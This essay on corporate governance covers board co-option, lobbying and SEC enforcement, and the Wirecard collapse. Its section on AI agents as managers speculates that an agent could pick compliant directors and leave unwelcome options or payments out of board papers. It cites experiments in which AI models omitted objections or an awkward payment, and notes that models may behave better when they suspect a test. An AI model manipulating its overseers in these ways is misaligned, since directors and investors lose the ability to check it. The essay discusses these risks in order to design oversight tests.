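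A shared supplier also raises an ordinary concern about auditor independence. Since 2000, the SEC has judged independence by whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. An investor might well doubt that if one developer supplied both the company's AI managers and the software that checks them, particularly if the audit could embarrass the developer.

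DeAngelo argues that an auditor fears losing a client because it profits from knowledge that a new auditor would need a year to acquire. If AI tools let any firm learn a client's business in a few days, competition would reduce that profit, and the auditor would have less to lose by refusing to sign off on the client's accounts. But the client could replace the auditor just as quickly, and keep searching until it found a firm that would sign.

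## How executives shape the boards that supervise them

A company's board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Its outside directors also choose the company's auditor. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) argues that boards seldom discover wrongdoing themselves and depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes reporters to find it. The paper also cites a survey, which included few Americans, in which 75% of directors said they set the company's strategy and direction but only 45% said they monitored top management.

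Executives can weaken a board's supervision by helping to choose the directors, deciding what the directors read, and arranging what the board discusses and when.

### Why success buys a friendlier board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board that the chief executive helps to choose can still supervise effectively. In their model, directors first judge the chief executive's ability from the company's results. They can hire someone else if they are disappointed, but if they are pleased, they negotiate with the chief executive over pay and who will fill empty board seats. Later the board decides whether to look for more evidence of ability, and a more independent board is more likely to look. Because new evidence can lead to dismissal, the chief executive wants a board that is less likely to look for it.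 The board concedes more in the negotiation when the chief executive seems much better than the likely successors.

The board concedes independence to the chief executive more readily than pay. It starts at the level of independence it thinks best, where a small drop does almost no harm, while each extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Suppose a drop of *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1, costs the company $10 million × *d*² and is worth $3 million × *d* to the chief executive. The board should keep conceding independence until the next small drop costs the company as much as it is worth to the chief executive, which happens when 20*d* = 3, or *d* = 0.15. The total drop costs the company $225,000 and is worth $450,000 to the chief executive, so a raise of the same value would cost the company twice as much.

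*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) tested such theories on data from 1920 to 2011. Boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer that executive stayed, especially after good results. This fits the model, but the effect of tenure was small. When companies hired a chief executive from outside, independence fell at first and then rose, which doesn't fit the model. Share prices tended to rise when powerful chief executives died in office, a sign that investors thought these executives had become entrenched.

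### Who puts directors forward

In the 1990s many chief executives openly took part in nominating directors. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) classed chief executives as involved if they sat on the nominating committee or if their company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest than other companies did. Investors also reacted less favorably when these companies appointed independent directors.

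Committees of independent directors now usually handle nominations, but executives still suggest candidates. Since 2003 the SEC has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) examined 20,746 appointments from 2010 to 2019 and found the disclosure for only 27% of them. Among those, search firms had recommended 42%, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or another executive about 20%. The true share for executives is probably higher, since companies have reason not to disclose their recommendations.

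Candidates recommended by executives were more common where the chief executive also chaired the board. After joining, they drew more opposition from shareholders at elections, which Ferri and colleagues take as a sign that they sided with management. The study can't show that the recommendation caused this. Even among candidates found by search firms, about a quarter had a direct connection to the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive.

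In 2011 investors criticized Hewlett-Packard's board for letting the new chief executive, Leo Apotheker, sit on a committee that looked for directors. The committee picked four people with professional ties to him.

### Counting the directors who arrived later

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this influence without needing to know who recommended whom. They defined co-option as

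co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office / board size

Another version of the measure weights each director by years of service, because newcomers may have less influence than veterans. For example, suppose a board has ten independent directors, each with six years of service when a new chief executive arrives. At the end of every year, two of the original directors leave and two new independent directors replace them.

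| Years since the chief executive arrived | Original directors left | Co-option | Co-option weighted by service | Independent directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

The original directors could still outvote the newcomers and dismiss the chief executive after two years, but not after three, even though the usual measure of independence had not changed.

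Coles and colleagues studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of a company's directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office, a share known as co-option. A rise of 32 percentage points in co-option, or about three seats on a ten-seat board, was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, roughly $345,000 a year. It was also associated with a link between poor share returns and dismissal that was almost two-thirds weaker. The share of independent directors predicted little about either. Independent directors seemed to be effective supervisors only if they had joined before the chief executive took office.

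Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure, so it might only reflect the power that comes with long service, but the results held after Coles and colleagues removed the effect of tenure. They also tested the results using a rule change from 2002, when stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add directors while the existing chief executive was in office, so a reform meant to strengthen boards increased co-option. The link with pay held up well in this test. The link with dismissal was less certain, partly because dismissals are rare and the researchers had to count any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed.

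The risks include fraud as well as high pay. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely in companies where the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Such appointments also made fraud easier to coordinate and made the chief executive less likely to lose the job once it was discovered. In an earlier summary, Khanna and colleagues report that of the standard safeguards, only an independent audit committee helped. Because undetected frauds leave no record, estimating how many companies commit fraud requires statistical assumptions. But the researchers got similar results when they used deaths among executives and directors, which change a chief executive's connections more or less at random.

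### Delaware's presumption of independence

Delaware moved in the other direction in March 2025. Its courts had long presumed directors to be independent. Under the new law, once a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, the director gets a "heightened" presumption of being disinterested in a deal to which they aren't a party, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Corporate Law Amendments*. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) notes that the presumption holds even if someone with an interest in the deal put the director on the board.

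Suppose a company buys a business from its own chief executive, and shareholders sue because the chief executive had picked the directors who approved the purchase. Under Delaware law, the shareholders now need substantial, specific facts about each director's interests or relationships, and the nomination alone isn't enough. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, objected that stock exchanges' tests of director independence can miss undisclosed conflicts because they generally rely on questionnaires that directors fill in themselves. Its letter appears in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025).

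The law has a reasonable purpose. Somebody has to nominate every director, and if that were enough to put a director's loyalty in doubt, shareholders could challenge almost any deal. But Coles and colleagues' results suggest that the exchange tests miss much of what matters. Competition between states also contributed to the law's passage, much as it influenced bank regulators. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many people saw the law as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving. The court upheld parts of the law in February 2026 but did not rule on the presumption. The two questions it answered concerned protection for approved deals and the law's effect on past ones, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

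### The case for friendly directors

A board also advises the chief executive, and it can't give good advice about problems it hasn't heard of. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive who confides in directors gets better advice but also gives them more grounds for interfering. The chief executive may therefore tell a strict board less, in which case shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one.

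Adams and colleagues describe another argument for a weaker board. Some of a chief executive's work pays off only years later, and a strong board could use the threat of dismissal to take back the reward. A chief executive who expects this has less reason to do such long-term work.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied the effects of rules that forced some companies to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where this was hard. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues judged the difficulty by how many financial analysts followed a company, how accurate the analysts' forecasts were and how closely those forecasts agreed.

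These findings suggest that adding strict outsiders to a board achieves little if they learn about the company only from the chief executive they supervise. But they don't justify letting chief executives choose their own directors, since a board can be friendly because its members know the business, even if the chief executive didn't choose them.

### What directors read and when they vote

In most companies, managers write the papers that directors read before a meeting. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues in which the chief executive knows what a project is worth and the board doesn't. If the board keeps only chief executives who undertake a project, the chief executive will go ahead whenever the project's value plus what the job is worth to the chief executive is above zero. A chief executive who values the job at $6 million will therefore confidently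 recommend a project that will lose $4 million. The directors may still prefer this retention rule to one that lets a chief executive do nothing, because they learn something from the project's result.

Directors with doubts may also keep them private. In a model by Warther, a director who criticizes the chief executive risks losing the seat if most of the others disagree. Several directors could therefore have the same worry without knowing that others share it. Stock exchange rules now require boards to hold some meetings without managers present, which should make it easier for directors to raise such doubts.

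Even with complete papers and frank directors, the order of business can decide the result. Imagine nine directors choosing whether to keep the current manager, promote a deputy or hire an outsider:

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Keep | Deputy | Outsider |
| Three | Deputy | Outsider | Keep |
| Three | Outsider | Keep | Deputy |

Suppose a board is choosing whether to keep its manager, promote the deputy or hire an outsider, and it votes on two options at a time. The manager beats the deputy by six votes to three, the deputy beats the outsider, and the outsider beats the manager. If the board first votes between the deputy and the outsider, the deputy wins and then loses to the manager. If it first votes between the manager and the deputy, the manager wins and then loses to the outsider. A manager who sets the agenda can therefore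 stay on without misleading anyone. This works only when the majority's preferences form a circle like this one and directors vote for the option they prefer in each round. A manager can usually get the same result more simply by leaving the unwelcome option off the agenda, or by raising it the day before a contract has to be signed.

### When the manager is an AI agent

A Delaware AI company would have one owner and no required board, but a larger company could place an AI agent under ordinary directors. Some of the research on human executives would not apply well to such an agent, because it has no use for higher pay and a director may feel no gratitude to software. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the agent would also have little bargaining power if the company could quickly rent an equally good one. It would have more if it alone could understand the company's records.

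The following is conjecture, but co-option may not depend on gratitude. An agent that helps with nominations could read every candidate's past votes and speeches and recommend those who rarely challenge management. The directors wouldn't have to know why it had recommended them. They would probably pass the exchange's independence tests, which cover jobs, business dealings and family ties, because an agent has no family and needn't have any dealings with them.

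Measuring co-option also requires a starting date, and it is unclear when an AI manager "takes office." Suppose an agent starts running a company in 2026 and helps choose four of its ten directors. In 2028 the developer replaces the underlying model with a new version. If the count restarts, co-option falls from 0.4 to zero, though no director has changed. Restarting makes sense for a human successor, who didn't choose the directors and may have different plans. But an updated agent may keep the old one's instructions, files and goals, and directors who suited the old version may suit the new one just as well. It seems safer to count from the day an AI agent first took part in nominations, and to restart only if the company has replaced the instructions, files and goals along with the model.

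The board should, though, treat an update as a new appointment when judging the agent's reliability. Models from the same developer can behave very differently, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's models showed, so a good record under the old version is limited evidence about the new one. Adams and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Hermalin in which more evidence about a manager is most useful when the board knows little about them, as it would just after an update.

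The agent would probably also write the board papers, and it could leave out colleagues' objections or an awkward payment. The teams in Shen and colleagues' experiment left members' objections out of their final proposals, and GPT-5.5 left an awkward payment out of its reply to an investor in Lynch and colleagues' simulation. Neither experiment involved a board, but a director would have trouble spotting either omission in a well-written paper. Asking the same model to summarize the paper might not help.

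AI could also make directors less dependent on these papers. If they can search the company's records with a tool that the agent doesn't control, they can learn about the company easily, and Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors are useful when such learning is easy. Adams and Ferreira's argument for a friendly board would also be somewhat weaker, since directors wouldn't need the manager to confide in them.

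To test whether a paper left out options, the board could ask a separate team to list the workable options before seeing the agent's list. Suppose the agent lists four, the team lists six, and two appear on both lists. The agent found a third of the team's options. If it also found a third of all workable options, there are about 12 in total, and about four are on neither list. Numbers this small give only a rough estimate. If the team used the same AI model as the agent, the lists would probably overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

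A board paper has to leave out most options to be readable, so which options it omits is more informative than how many. Over a year, the directors could have advisers send the agent 20 sound proposals, ten of which would reduce its authority, for instance by giving a person the final say over large purchases. If the board received nine of the other ten proposals but only three of those that would reduce the agent's authority, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The proposals would have to look genuine, because some models behave better when they suspect a test, and the directors would have to plan the test outside the company email, which the agent can read.

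## Whether lobbying and connections delay the discovery of fraud

When a large company's fraud becomes public, its shares can lose a fifth of their value in a day. Managers who have committed fraud therefore gain from every month it stays hidden, and lobbying may help them delay its discovery. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2011) tested this on frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1998 and 2004.

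### Frauds that lasted longer

Yu and Yu's 2008 draft describes the sample of 205 frauds, each of which led to a class-action settlement of at least $2.5 million. Companies that lobbied the federal government committed 68 of them. Their frauds lasted 711 days on average before anyone exposed them, compared with 594 days at the other companies.

A gap of 117 days would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence by itself. But lobbying companies tend to be large, and frauds at large companies were discovered sooner. When Yu and Yu compared companies of similar size in the same industry, the gap grew to about 300 days, and it stayed above 240 days when they added further controls.

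The paper also reports that regulators were 38% less likely to be the first to expose a fraud if the company lobbied. This finding rests on very few cases. Regulators were first to expose eight of the 68 frauds at lobbying companies, or 12%. At the 19% rate for other companies, they would have been first to expose about 13.

Lobbying spending was also higher during the frauds. The 57 companies in the sample that lobbied spent an average of $2.08 million a year while committing fraud, 29% more than the $1.61 million they averaged in other years. Because this compares each company with itself, lasting differences between companies, such as industry, can't explain the gap. However, the other years include those after discovery, when a company may cut lobbying along with other spending, so part of the gap may be a fall after the fraud rather than a rise during it. Yu and Yu also used total lobbying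 spending, which doesn't show whether any of the extra money went to lobbying about enforcement.

The result on delay may have another problem. Yu and Yu counted a company as lobbying if it lobbied at any time in the period. A company whose fraud came to light early may have collapsed before it could start lobbying, so lobbying could be correlated with longer frauds even if it did not delay their discovery.

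Yu and Yu estimate that putting off the average loss in market value by 90 days was worth about $41 million to a lobbying company. If lobbying did cause the delay, that was roughly ten times what the company spent on it over two years. The delay also gave executives and directors more time to sell their shares. At lobbying companies they sold an average of $440 million in shares during the fraud, against $117 million at other companies, and the gap was no smaller when Yu and Yu compared companies of similar size in the same industry. An AI manager would have no shares to sell, but its owner might.

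### Two explanations for the same record

Studies of enforcement can count only the frauds that somebody found. The number of cases against a group of companies is the number of frauds they commit, *F*, multiplied by the share that comes to light, *d*:

cases = *F* × *d*

Suppose regulators bring 20 cases against 1,000 companies with political connections and 36 cases against 1,000 similar companies without them. The connections may protect companies that commit fraud, or the connected companies may commit less of it:

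| Explanation | Frauds at connected companies | Share found | Frauds at other companies | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | 100 | 20% | 100 | 36% |
| Better conduct | 56 | 36% | 100 | 36% |

Both rows produce the same 20 and 36 cases. Better conduct is a plausible explanation, since a company that deals with the government every week may have a larger legal department and more to lose from a scandal.

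Yu and Yu's estimate of the delay has a related gap because it leaves out frauds that were still hidden in 2004. If lobbying kept some of those hidden permanently, its true effect is larger than they estimated.

### Companies with a known problem

One way to reduce the difficulty is to start with companies that have already admitted an error. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) examines whether the SEC took action after restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. The study covered more than 7,300 restatements from 1996 to 2006, according to the International Business Times.

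The SEC was less likely to act against politically connected companies, and it penalized them less when it did. Companies that gave $1 million more over five years through their political committees were about half as likely to face a case. Donations helped most when the recipients were well placed to pressure the SEC. Lobbying the SEC directly, or through former SEC employees, was associated with a larger benefit than other lobbying.

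Correia suggests that political connections can protect a company even if no politician intervenes. Congress sets the SEC's budget, so officials who know that a company is well connected may expect trouble if they investigate it and choose another target. They have to pass over many cases anyway because the agency has few investigators. A former SEC lawyer told the International Business Times that it had only about 1,000 enforcement staff.

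The weakness is that restatements range from honest mistakes to fraud, so if connected companies' errors were more often honest, the SEC was right to leave them alone. *Negation of Sanctions* narrows the comparison further, to executives the government had already accused of fraud. An extra $10,000 a year in political donations was associated with a ban on running companies 53 days shorter and a fine smaller by 1.88% of annual pay, or about $60,000 for the average executive in the sample. But executives who donate more may also hire better lawyers, which could explain the lighter penalties.

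*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) covered all American commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. To separate the effect of lobbying from differences in conduct, Lambert used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes how much a bank lobbies but doesn't otherwise affect how regulators treat it. For example, suppose banks near Washington lobbied more because the trip was shorter, and their location had no other effect on how regulators treated them. If regulators also punished those banks less, lobbying would be the likely reason. The method is never conclusive, because nobody can fully rule out other effects.

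Lambert also found that lobbying banks took more risks and performed worse than other banks, which suggests that they did not behave better. This makes Lambert's study the most persuasive of these studies on whether lobbying protects banks. Even so, the Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a brief on the study, acknowledges that banks may lobby partly to give regulators information. Some of that information could justify leniency.

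### Politicians who need no persuading

A politician may protect a local company without being lobbied. Mehta and Zhao (2020), in *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, studied members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC. These members were 31% more likely to lose a reelection campaign after the SEC took action against a company in their area. Companies in their districts faced fewer SEC actions and smaller penalties than other companies.

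Committee members may represent districts with unusual companies, so this pattern alone wouldn't prove much. Mehta and Zhao found stronger evidence in the timing of cases, because the dates on which the SEC announced them looked opportunistic around these members' elections. An upcoming election doesn't make a company's accounts more honest, so a link between elections and announcement dates points to politics.

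This is capture, as defined here, only if the company caused it. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, a 2015 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that political influence on the SEC may reflect what voters want, regardless of a company's connections.

The sudden death of a politician would be a cleaner test because it ends a company's connection without changing the company's conduct. Yu and Yu cite several studies in which share prices fell after a politician's death, illness or departure from office. These show that investors valued the connections, but not that the connections hid anything. An equally sudden change in enforcement against the same companies would be much stronger evidence.

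By contrast, *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) examined the letters in which SEC staff question companies about their published reports, and found that connected companies were more likely to go through such a review. Their reviews also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Heese and colleagues consider these findings inconsistent with capture.

Their result is compatible with Correia's, because an agency can ask a company many questions and still decline to punish it. But it also suggests a possible mechanism for the "better conduct" explanation. If closer questioning makes connected companies correct their reports earlier, they would face fewer enforcement actions without anyone protecting them.

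### How much fraud stays hidden

The collapse of Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much fraud overseers normally miss. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look hard for old problems. Reporters and investors were also searching these companies for frauds like Enron's.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, too early for the scandal to have deterred it.

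The calculation needs two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of their fraud. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then

*d* = rate of discovery at other companies / rate of discovery at former Andersen clients

For example, if investigators found fraud at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, *d* would be one-third. The actual estimates of *d* ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered to 52% for the SEC's accounting cases. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). They conclude that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here mostly means allegations that companies settled, since few such cases reach a verdict.

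The first assumption held up well. On eight measures of misconduct, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies before the scandal, and the difference between the groups disappeared again in 2004–2006. The second assumption, that the new auditors found all the fraud, is surely too strong. If they missed some, the usual rate of discovery is even lower than one-third. But nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections that a calmer auditor would reasonably have let pass, which would make the amount of undetected fraud look too large.

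Yu and Yu took their 205 frauds from an earlier dataset by the same three researchers. If those were a third of the total, about 400 more stayed hidden. Nobody knows how many of the 400 were at companies that lobbied, and including them could make the estimated effect of lobbying much larger or eliminate it.

The share of fraud that comes to light also depends on who runs the regulator. The SEC took 30% fewer actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025 than the year before, according to NYU's *SEED Findings on the SEC Enforcement Actions against Public Companies* (2025). The number of respondents in its accounting and auditing actions fell from 38 in 2024 to 11 in 2025, as JD Supra's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* reports, and 98% of the year's settlement money dated from the three weeks before the SEC's chair resigned in January. The new enforcement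 director, Margaret Ryan, has said she cares more about the quality of investigations than their number, which may be sensible. But companies can't have become that much more honest in a year, so a clean enforcement record is now weaker evidence of good conduct. The frauds Yu and Yu studied and the restatements Correia studied are also about 20 years old, so their exact figures may not apply to today's SEC.

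### When an investigation begins

An overseer knows which companies it is investigating, even though it can't observe hidden fraud. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* uses nearly two decades of SEC investigation records, some obtained through a freedom-of-information request, to study how companies respond to being investigated. Politically active companies raised their lobbying spending by about 32% on average once an investigation began.

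A company in trouble might have increased its lobbying even without an investigation. Steel therefore also used the SEC's tendency to investigate whole industries at once and differences in backlog among its regional offices, which affect a company's chance of being under investigation but have little to do with its own plans. Both gave similar results. Chief executives also donated more and shifted their donations toward sitting politicians. The study doesn't show how much of the extra lobbying concerned the SEC, or whether it worked.

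About half of the investigations involved companies that lobbied, more than twice the rate among companies generally. An overseer therefore learns little from learning that a company under investigation has lobbyists. A rise in spending is more informative than a high level, but a 32% rise isn't unusual by itself. In the invented spending model used earlier for Larkfield Freight, nearly three in ten ordinary companies would exceed their predicted spending by that much by chance.

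What a company lobbies about is better evidence of wrongdoing than how much it spends. Suppose Larkfield is under investigation by the agency that inspects its trucks, and for the first time it starts lobbying Congress to cut that agency's budget. Suppose also that 30% of companies with something serious to hide would do this, but only 5% of innocent ones. An overseer who had put the chance of serious wrongdoing at 20% should raise it to 60%. If the overseer knew only that Larkfield spent heavily on lobbying, which 30% of guilty companies and 25% of innocent ones do, the estimate should rise only to 23%. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. An innocent company may lobby against an investigator it thinks is treating it unfairly.

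Public reports would miss some of this activity because the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't count what a company tells an agency about the agency's investigation of it as lobbying, since a company has to be able to defend itself. Steel proposes stronger disclosure rules for lobbying related to enforcement. Meanwhile, from the day an investigation opens, an agency could keep its own list of who contacts it and ask legislators' offices to do the same.

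No study has tested any of this on AI-run organizations. The pressure that Correia describes comes from Congress, so it would presumably protect a well-connected company whether people or AI agents ran it. How an agent would react to an investigation is conjecture, but one told to end it as cheaply as possible might start lobbying within hours.

The overseers of AI-run companies could estimate how much misconduct they miss, without waiting for another collapse like Arthur Andersen's, by choosing some companies at random each year and checking them as thoroughly as possible. If these checks found serious misconduct at 6% of companies while ordinary inspections found it at 2%, ordinary inspections would be missing about two-thirds of it. Comparing the randomly chosen companies that lobby with those that don't would also help to show whether companies that lobby are caught less often because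 they are protected or because they behave better, since a company's connections couldn't affect whether it was chosen. With only a few dozen AI-run companies to check, a reliable answer would take years.

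## Wirecard and the German financial regulator

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard shows more about why overseers miss fraud than statistics usually can, because two official reviews later reconstructed much of what its overseers knew and did. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, days after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as bank balances probably didn't exist. Sixteen months earlier, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had banned new bets against the company's shares. It then filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors against two journalists who had written about Wirecard.

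### Early warnings

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It claimed that in countries where it had no license, partner companies handled the payments and owed it a share of the income. Most of this supposed business ran through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The judges in the current criminal trial have found no sign that the business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

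A private panel called FREP was the first to examine listed companies' accounts. BaFin could take over only if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the result, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work. This account comes mostly from *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. BaFin directly supervised only Wirecard's small bank and not the group, as Germany's finance ministry, the Bundesfinanzministerium, later told parliament.

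The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. That autumn Wirecard agreed to pay about €340 million for a group of Indian payment businesses, and the newspaper found that their key assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. In February 2016 an unknown research firm called Zatarra accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering.

BaFin responded in March 2016 by investigating traders who had bet on a fall in the share price. In May it sent FREP a magazine article about the allegations, since FREP was already examining the 2014 accounts. A whistleblower wrote to FREP that September. FREP closed the examination in December without finding an error. Two months later, BaFin asked whether another critical article changed anything, and FREP replied that it didn't. Neither body selected the 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination when they came out. In September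 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

### The ban on short selling

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. A whistleblower had given the newspaper internal documents, including a preliminary report by Wirecard's outside lawyers that described evidence of serious forgery offenses. Singapore's police searched the company's offices there on 8 February.

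Short sellers gain from news like this. They borrow a share, sell it for, say, €150, and buy it back for €100 if the price falls. A short seller can make the same profit by spreading a false rumor, and BaFin has a duty to stop that. On 1 February it opened an investigation into possible manipulation of Wirecard's shares.

BaFin also had the accusations against Wirecard checked, asking FREP on Friday 15 February to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. According to testimony at the later parliamentary inquiry, a lawyer for Wirecard told Munich prosecutors around the same time that people linked to Bloomberg journalists were demanding money from the company and threatening more bad coverage. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin. Nobody has since produced evidence for the lawyer's claim.

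Elisabeth Roegele, BaFin's executive director for securities, worked on the short-selling ban from Friday 15 to Monday 18 February, according to a summary of the hearings by the law firm Pinsent Masons (2021). BaFin used Article 20 of the EU's Short Selling Regulation, which lets a national regulator restrict short selling when exceptional events seriously threaten financial stability or market confidence. For two months, the order barred everyone except market makers from opening or increasing a net short position in Wirecard, even within a single day. BaFin notified ESMA on the Sunday, and ESMA supported the measure.

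The stated reason for the ban was the volatility of Wirecard's shares after the newspaper's reports, according to Reuters' *German market regulator lifts short sale ban on Wirecard* (2019). The regulation doesn't require a regulator to find out whether bad news is true before acting. Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock* reported that the shares soared on news of the ban, so investors seem to have taken it as support for Wirecard anyway.

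### The complaint against journalists

On 26 March Wirecard announced that its lawyers had finished their investigation and found some accounting errors. The errors changed its 2017 revenue of €1.5 billion by only €1.5 million. Three days later the Financial Times questioned whether the partner companies' business was real. Its reporters had looked for the partners' offices and found that they were tiny or did not exist.

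On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint in Munich against several traders and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation. It suspected that traders had known about the articles before they appeared. Under EU law, market manipulation includes spreading information that the writer knew, or should have known, was false or misleading. FREP was still checking whether Wirecard's accounts were correct, so BaFin couldn't yet know whether the articles were misleading. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

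On 24 April the newspaper reported that three partners had produced 95% of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The next day Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with a clean opinion from its auditor, EY.

### The special audit and the collapse

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal records that listed 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through the partner in Dubai. Eight had already stopped trading by then, and another 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. BaFin asked FREP to look into this, and Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit. FREP then decided to wait for KPMG's results before finishing its own examination.

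KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not confirm that the partner business existed, but Wirecard told investors that the audit had found no incriminating evidence. BaFin then used much the same power against Wirecard as it had used against the company's critics. It opened a market manipulation investigation into Wirecard's statement on 29 April and filed a criminal complaint against the company on 2 June.

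On 16 June EY told Wirecard that, according to the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion in trust, the confirmations of those balances were forged. BaFin informed prosecutors on 18 June, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

### What Wirecard did to its overseers and critics

Wirecard deceived several overseers directly. EY received forged bank confirmations, which it could have exposed earlier by contacting the bank itself. FREP based its examination largely on information from Wirecard. Four days after filing for insolvency, the company wrote that it could not say which of this information was still reliable. The extortion story also came from Wirecard, and it is the clearest example of the company influencing BaFin's decision about Wirecard's critics. *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, Landgraf's commentary on the parliamentary report, places the connection between the Munich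 prosecutors and BaFin at the center of the failure.

Wirecard also put pressure on its critics directly. It sued the Financial Times in March 2019. Dan McCrum, one of the two journalists BaFin had reported, describes in *Money Men* (2022) how private investigators followed short sellers in London and tried to show that the newspaper was leaking its stories to traders. The research group Citizen Lab found in *Dark Basin* (2020) that hackers for hire had targeted journalists and investors critical of Wirecard, but did not show that Wirecard had hired them.

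Lobbying is a weaker explanation. In its dissent from the inquiry's findings, *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the far-right party AfD wrote that Wirecard employed an army of expensive lobbyists. In the best-known case, former defense minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg briefed Chancellor Angela Merkel before she went to Beijing in September 2019 and raised Wirecard's planned purchase of a Chinese company. This was seven months after the ban, and it concerned access to China rather than BaFin.

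A lobbyist could also have reached BaFin through the finance ministry, which oversees it. BaFin sent the ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some before BaFin acted. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's actions, but it did not receive a full record of phone calls between the two.

### Weaknesses that Wirecard didn't create

The division of work between BaFin and FREP seems to be the main reason the examination of the accounts went badly. BaFin could take over early only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but ESMA found that FREP gave BaFin too little information to judge that work. As late as 14 May 2020, BaFin concluded that it had no such doubts. Neither body could order a forensic investigation. The law required both to report suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they thought they needed strong evidence first, and they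 may have lacked the powers to collect it.

BaFin had much stronger powers over trading than over company accounts. It could ban short sales on its own authority within a weekend, whereas FREP took almost 17 months to conclude that the half-year accounts were wrong. Some of the apparent bias against critics may therefore have come from German law, which made it easier to act against critics than against the company.

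BaFin's teams also communicated badly with each other. The staff responsible for accounts didn't know about some of the critical articles, even ones that caused a sharp fall in Wirecard's share price. Colleagues elsewhere in BaFin received a complaint that should have raised questions about Wirecard's accounts, but didn't pass it on because they thought it concerned only other teams.

Some members of the BaFin team that investigates market abuse traded Wirecard securities. An official who owns a company's shares loses money if its critics are right, so this was a serious conflict of interest. BaFin replied that nobody directly responsible for Wirecard had traded its shares, and there is no evidence that the trades affected a decision. But BaFin didn't track what its staff owned after hiring them, so it couldn't have spotted most such conflicts.

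The two bodies that enforced accounting rules did not depend on Wirecard's money. Listed companies funded this enforcement through annual fees of at most €40,000 each, which totalled about €8.7 million in 2020. Losing Wirecard's fee would have reduced that total by less than 0.5%.

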